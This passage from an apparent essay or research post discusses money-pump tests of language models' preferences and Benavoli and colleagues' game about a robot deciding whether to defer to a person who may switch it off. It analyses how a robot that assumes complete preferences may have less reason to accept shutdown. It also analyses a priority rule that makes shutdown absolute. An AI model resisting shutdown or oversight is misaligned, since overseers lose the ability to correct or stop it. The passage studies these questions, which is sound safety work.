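A better test would give the model one option and offer to trade it for another. Suppose the model refuses to trade A for B+ and refuses to trade B for A+, but accepts improvements to either option. Indifference can't explain this pattern, and noise is unlikely to if the pattern survives rewording. The tester could then offer the single-souring trades and see whether the model ends up with A−. Neither Mazeika and colleagues nor Ajayi and colleagues did this, so their results don't show whether larger models are harder to money-pump.

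### When people have to choose

Developers also use forced choices to train language models, by asking people which of two answers they prefer. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that this can make an AI system less safe. They study a game in which a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences, which it must learn from the person's choices. The robot can act, do nothing, or defer to the person, who may switch it off.

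If the person is fully rational, the robot always does best to defer. If the person makes mistakes, the robot will stay under their supervision only if it also accounts for its own uncertainty about what they want. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person who must choose between options they can't compare will look like someone who makes mistakes. Asked twice to choose between law and music, they may choose law the first time and music the second. A robot that assumes complete preferences will treat one of these choices as a mistake, which gives it less reason to defer. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the robot's model of the person has to allow for incomplete preferences.

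This is a good reason to let people answer "I can't compare these", but it doesn't settle whether a capable agent can safely have gaps in its own preferences. The person in the argument faces the same pair of options more than once, and switching between law and music doesn't leave them worse off by their own preferences. The result about forced choice doesn't show that a robot acting on incomplete preferences would refuse A− after giving up A. The robot would still need a rule such as DSM to do that.

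Their solution to the shutdown problem doesn't depend on preference gaps either. They give the instruction to shut down absolute priority over the robot's other tasks, so no amount of success at those tasks can outweigh disobeying it. Such a ranking can be complete, but it violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, because the robot would not accept even a tiny added chance of disobedience in order to do its other tasks better.
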